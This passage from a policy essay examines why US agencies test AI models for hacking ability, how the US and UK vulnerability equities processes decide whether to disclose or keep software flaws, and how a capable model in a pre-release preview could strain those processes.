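But ease of testing does not fully explain the choice of subjects. Chemical and biological weapons came before cyber in both White House documents of 2023, although they are harder to test for. The government also ordered nuclear tests that needed secret data, special facilities and cleared staff. Some of those nuclear tests were to be automatic, since a computer can mark multiple-choice questions on any subject. Cyber has the advantage that a computer can also check whether a model has completed a practical task, such as breaking into a machine.

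Officials chose what to test mainly according to the harm they feared. Cyber tests cost little, so they could then become more frequent and more detailed. Their results were also easier to publish, because a score out of 40 is easier to report and compare than an expert's opinion of an essay.

By 2026, the models' performance was probably a more important reason than either cost or the agencies' interests. Defense One (2026) reported that the administration changed its approach to AI that spring because of Anthropic's Mythos, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had added to the concern in Washington. The arrival of Mythos two months before the White House's June 2026 order can explain why the order came then and not a year earlier. The NSA's clearances, secret knowledge and interest in hacking tools cannot explain the timing, because the agency had them throughout this period.

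The NSA's expertise and access to secrets are a convincing explanation for why the White House chose the agency's director to decide which models the order covers. The White House wanted a classified benchmark and needed an agency that could build one. Better models do not explain the choice, because the Commerce Department had tested models for hacking ability since 2024 and could have kept the leading role. Officials evidently paid attention to who would do what, since the final order has the commerce secretary work through the director of NIST, the department's standards agency, a detail that Defense One noted was missing from an earlier draft.

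The three explanations therefore apply to different decisions. Researchers and companies helped put cyber on the agenda because models that could program were likely to become good at hacking. Low cost shaped the tests. The agencies took part in the work because of the advantages they had, and Mythos then made the subject urgent.

### What difference clearances make

Security clearances do more to explain who tests AI models, and how, than which subjects governments test. US AISI used public tasks to test whether models can break into computers, while the NSA has a secret benchmark for the same ability.

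A security clearance helps a tester when the task copies a secret foreign operation, the target is a classified network, or the result might reveal a weakness that an enemy could exploit. None of these applies to an ordinary practice network with known flaws, so private companies and universities can test a model on one. From such tests, the manager of Brackwell Freight, the invented haulage company, would learn most of what matters about the criminals likely to attack it.

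Governments can also use experts with security clearances without making the whole test secret, as US AISI did when NSA and CISA experts reviewed o1's attempts at public tasks. US AISI could have published a short summary of their opinions without revealing any secrets. The use of a fully classified benchmark in 2026 was therefore a policy decision rather than a requirement of the subject.

### An agency that both uses and reports flaws

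The NSA and GCHQ know how to judge a hacking tool because they carry out hacking operations themselves. For the same reason, they may want to keep secret the flaws that a model finds during testing. The US and UK both have procedures for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for use in spying.

The American procedure is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests that officials have to weigh. The Trump administration published a new version in November 2017. According to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017), the administration was responding to demands for openness after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked secret NSA hacking tools. The leak included EternalBlue, which criminals and hostile states could then use too.

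Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), when the government learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known, representatives of several agencies weigh the value of using it against the danger of leaving it open. The default is to disclose the flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it.

In Britain, a technical panel examines the flaw first. Its experts come from GCHQ, the NCSC, the other intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence, according to IPCO, which oversees the procedure. GCHQ's Equity Board is above the panel. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that the third body is an oversight committee and that the NCSC takes part at every stage. Officials review each decision within twelve months, or sooner if they receive new evidence.

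They have to consider how likely someone else is to find and exploit the flaw, which parts of the economy it exposes and how much damage an attack could do. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* reported that the NCSC's chief executive, then Ciaran Martin, had the final review. This gives the defensive side a strong formal position, but Hannigan noted that the chief executive reports to the director of GCHQ, the agency that wants to use the flaw for spying.

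The balance between the two sides has been a problem before. Hannigan wrote that many GCHQ staff once saw information security as secondary and unglamorous, and a posting to CESG as a step back or down. He credited two of his predecessors with doing much to change this. Still, a written procedure may not protect the public well if the people who argue for disclosure have less influence than their colleagues.

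### The agencies' defence and their critics

Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director when the British process became public, said that GCHQ discloses flaws by default and needs a very good reason not to. He called the idea of disclosing everything "naïve". He also argued that separating the NCSC from GCHQ would make things worse, because the intelligence agencies would keep looking for flaws but the NCSC would be less likely to see them or have a say in what happened to them.

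According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended the American process by arguing that the government might need some flaws against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". IPCO gives similar examples for Britain, such as preventing terrorist attacks and identifying people who sexually exploit children. An agency that disclosed every flaw would lose some of these benefits.

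Critics mostly object to who makes the decisions. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the publication of the British process in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, but complained that the decision-makers seemed to come almost exclusively from the intelligence services. It wanted industry and non-governmental organisations to take part. SecurityWeek similarly complained that only government agencies decide in both countries. It said the British process involved only GCHQ and the NCSC, but the panel also includes the Ministry of Defence and other intelligence agencies.

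Jake Moore of the security company ESET pointed to the harm that keeping flaws secret can cause. The NSA had kept the flaw behind the EternalBlue hacking tool secret before there was a fix, and the WannaCry ransomware later used the leaked tool. Levy's argument does not cover this risk, because including a defensive representative in the discussion cannot protect anyone if a secret flaw leaks afterwards.

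Outsiders have little evidence for judging how well either process works. Lawfare noted this lack of data when discussing a major flaw that the NCSC had reported to Microsoft. That disclosure shows that the NCSC does report important flaws, but not how many it keeps. Even if GCHQ disclosed 95 of 100 flaws it found, the five it kept could be the most dangerous.

Britain has somewhat better independent oversight. In 2018, GCHQ invited the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to examine its process, and IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes the first inspections. The inspectors made two visits that year and recommended changes, including to how GCHQ makes its decisions. Since December 2022 this oversight has had a legal basis and no longer depends on GCHQ's invitation. The public cannot see the secret material that the commissioner can, so it still has to trust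 the commissioner's judgement.

### What AI testing changes

AI testing could put both processes under much more pressure. Suppose the NSA is examining Tern, a new model from the fictional company Fennimore, during the 30-day preview, and Tern finds 3,000 unknown flaws in widely used software. A panel of five experts spending two hours on each flaw would need 6,000 hours, or about three and a half years of working together full-time. The agency would have to automate most of the decisions, disclose most of the flaws without discussion, or let a backlog build.

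A good model also makes others more likely to find the same flaw. Suppose officials keep 20 flaws secret for a year. If outsiders have a 5% chance of finding each one, they will find one on average. If anyone can buy a model like Tern and the chance rises to 60%, they will find 12 on average. Once Tern is on sale, officials therefore have a much stronger reason to disclose the flaws they find with it than they had to disclose flaws that took a skilled person months to find.

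During the preview, the incentive is the opposite. Fennimore and the government may be the only ones with access to Tern, so no one else is likely to know about a flaw that only Tern can find. An NSA hacker could exploit such a flaw for several weeks with little risk of a rival discovering it. The preview is meant to improve security, but it could also give the agency a temporary supply of secret flaws.

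The June 2026 White House order, recorded in the Federal Register, partly addresses this. It directs the Treasury, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, to form a clearinghouse with companies to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. This gives the NSA an official role in fixing flaws that AI discovers. But the order does not require the agency to send the clearinghouse every flaw it finds while testing a model, and it does not mention the equities process. A flaw that Tern finds could go to the clearinghouse for repair or to officials who may decide to keep it.

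The White House could remove most of this conflict by requiring the NSA to report any software flaw it finds using a company's unreleased model, so that the flaw can be fixed. The agency would lose some opportunities to spy, and it might have to briefly delay a few reports to avoid exposing an ongoing operation. A company could then give the NSA early access without worrying that its model would help keep its own customers' software insecure.
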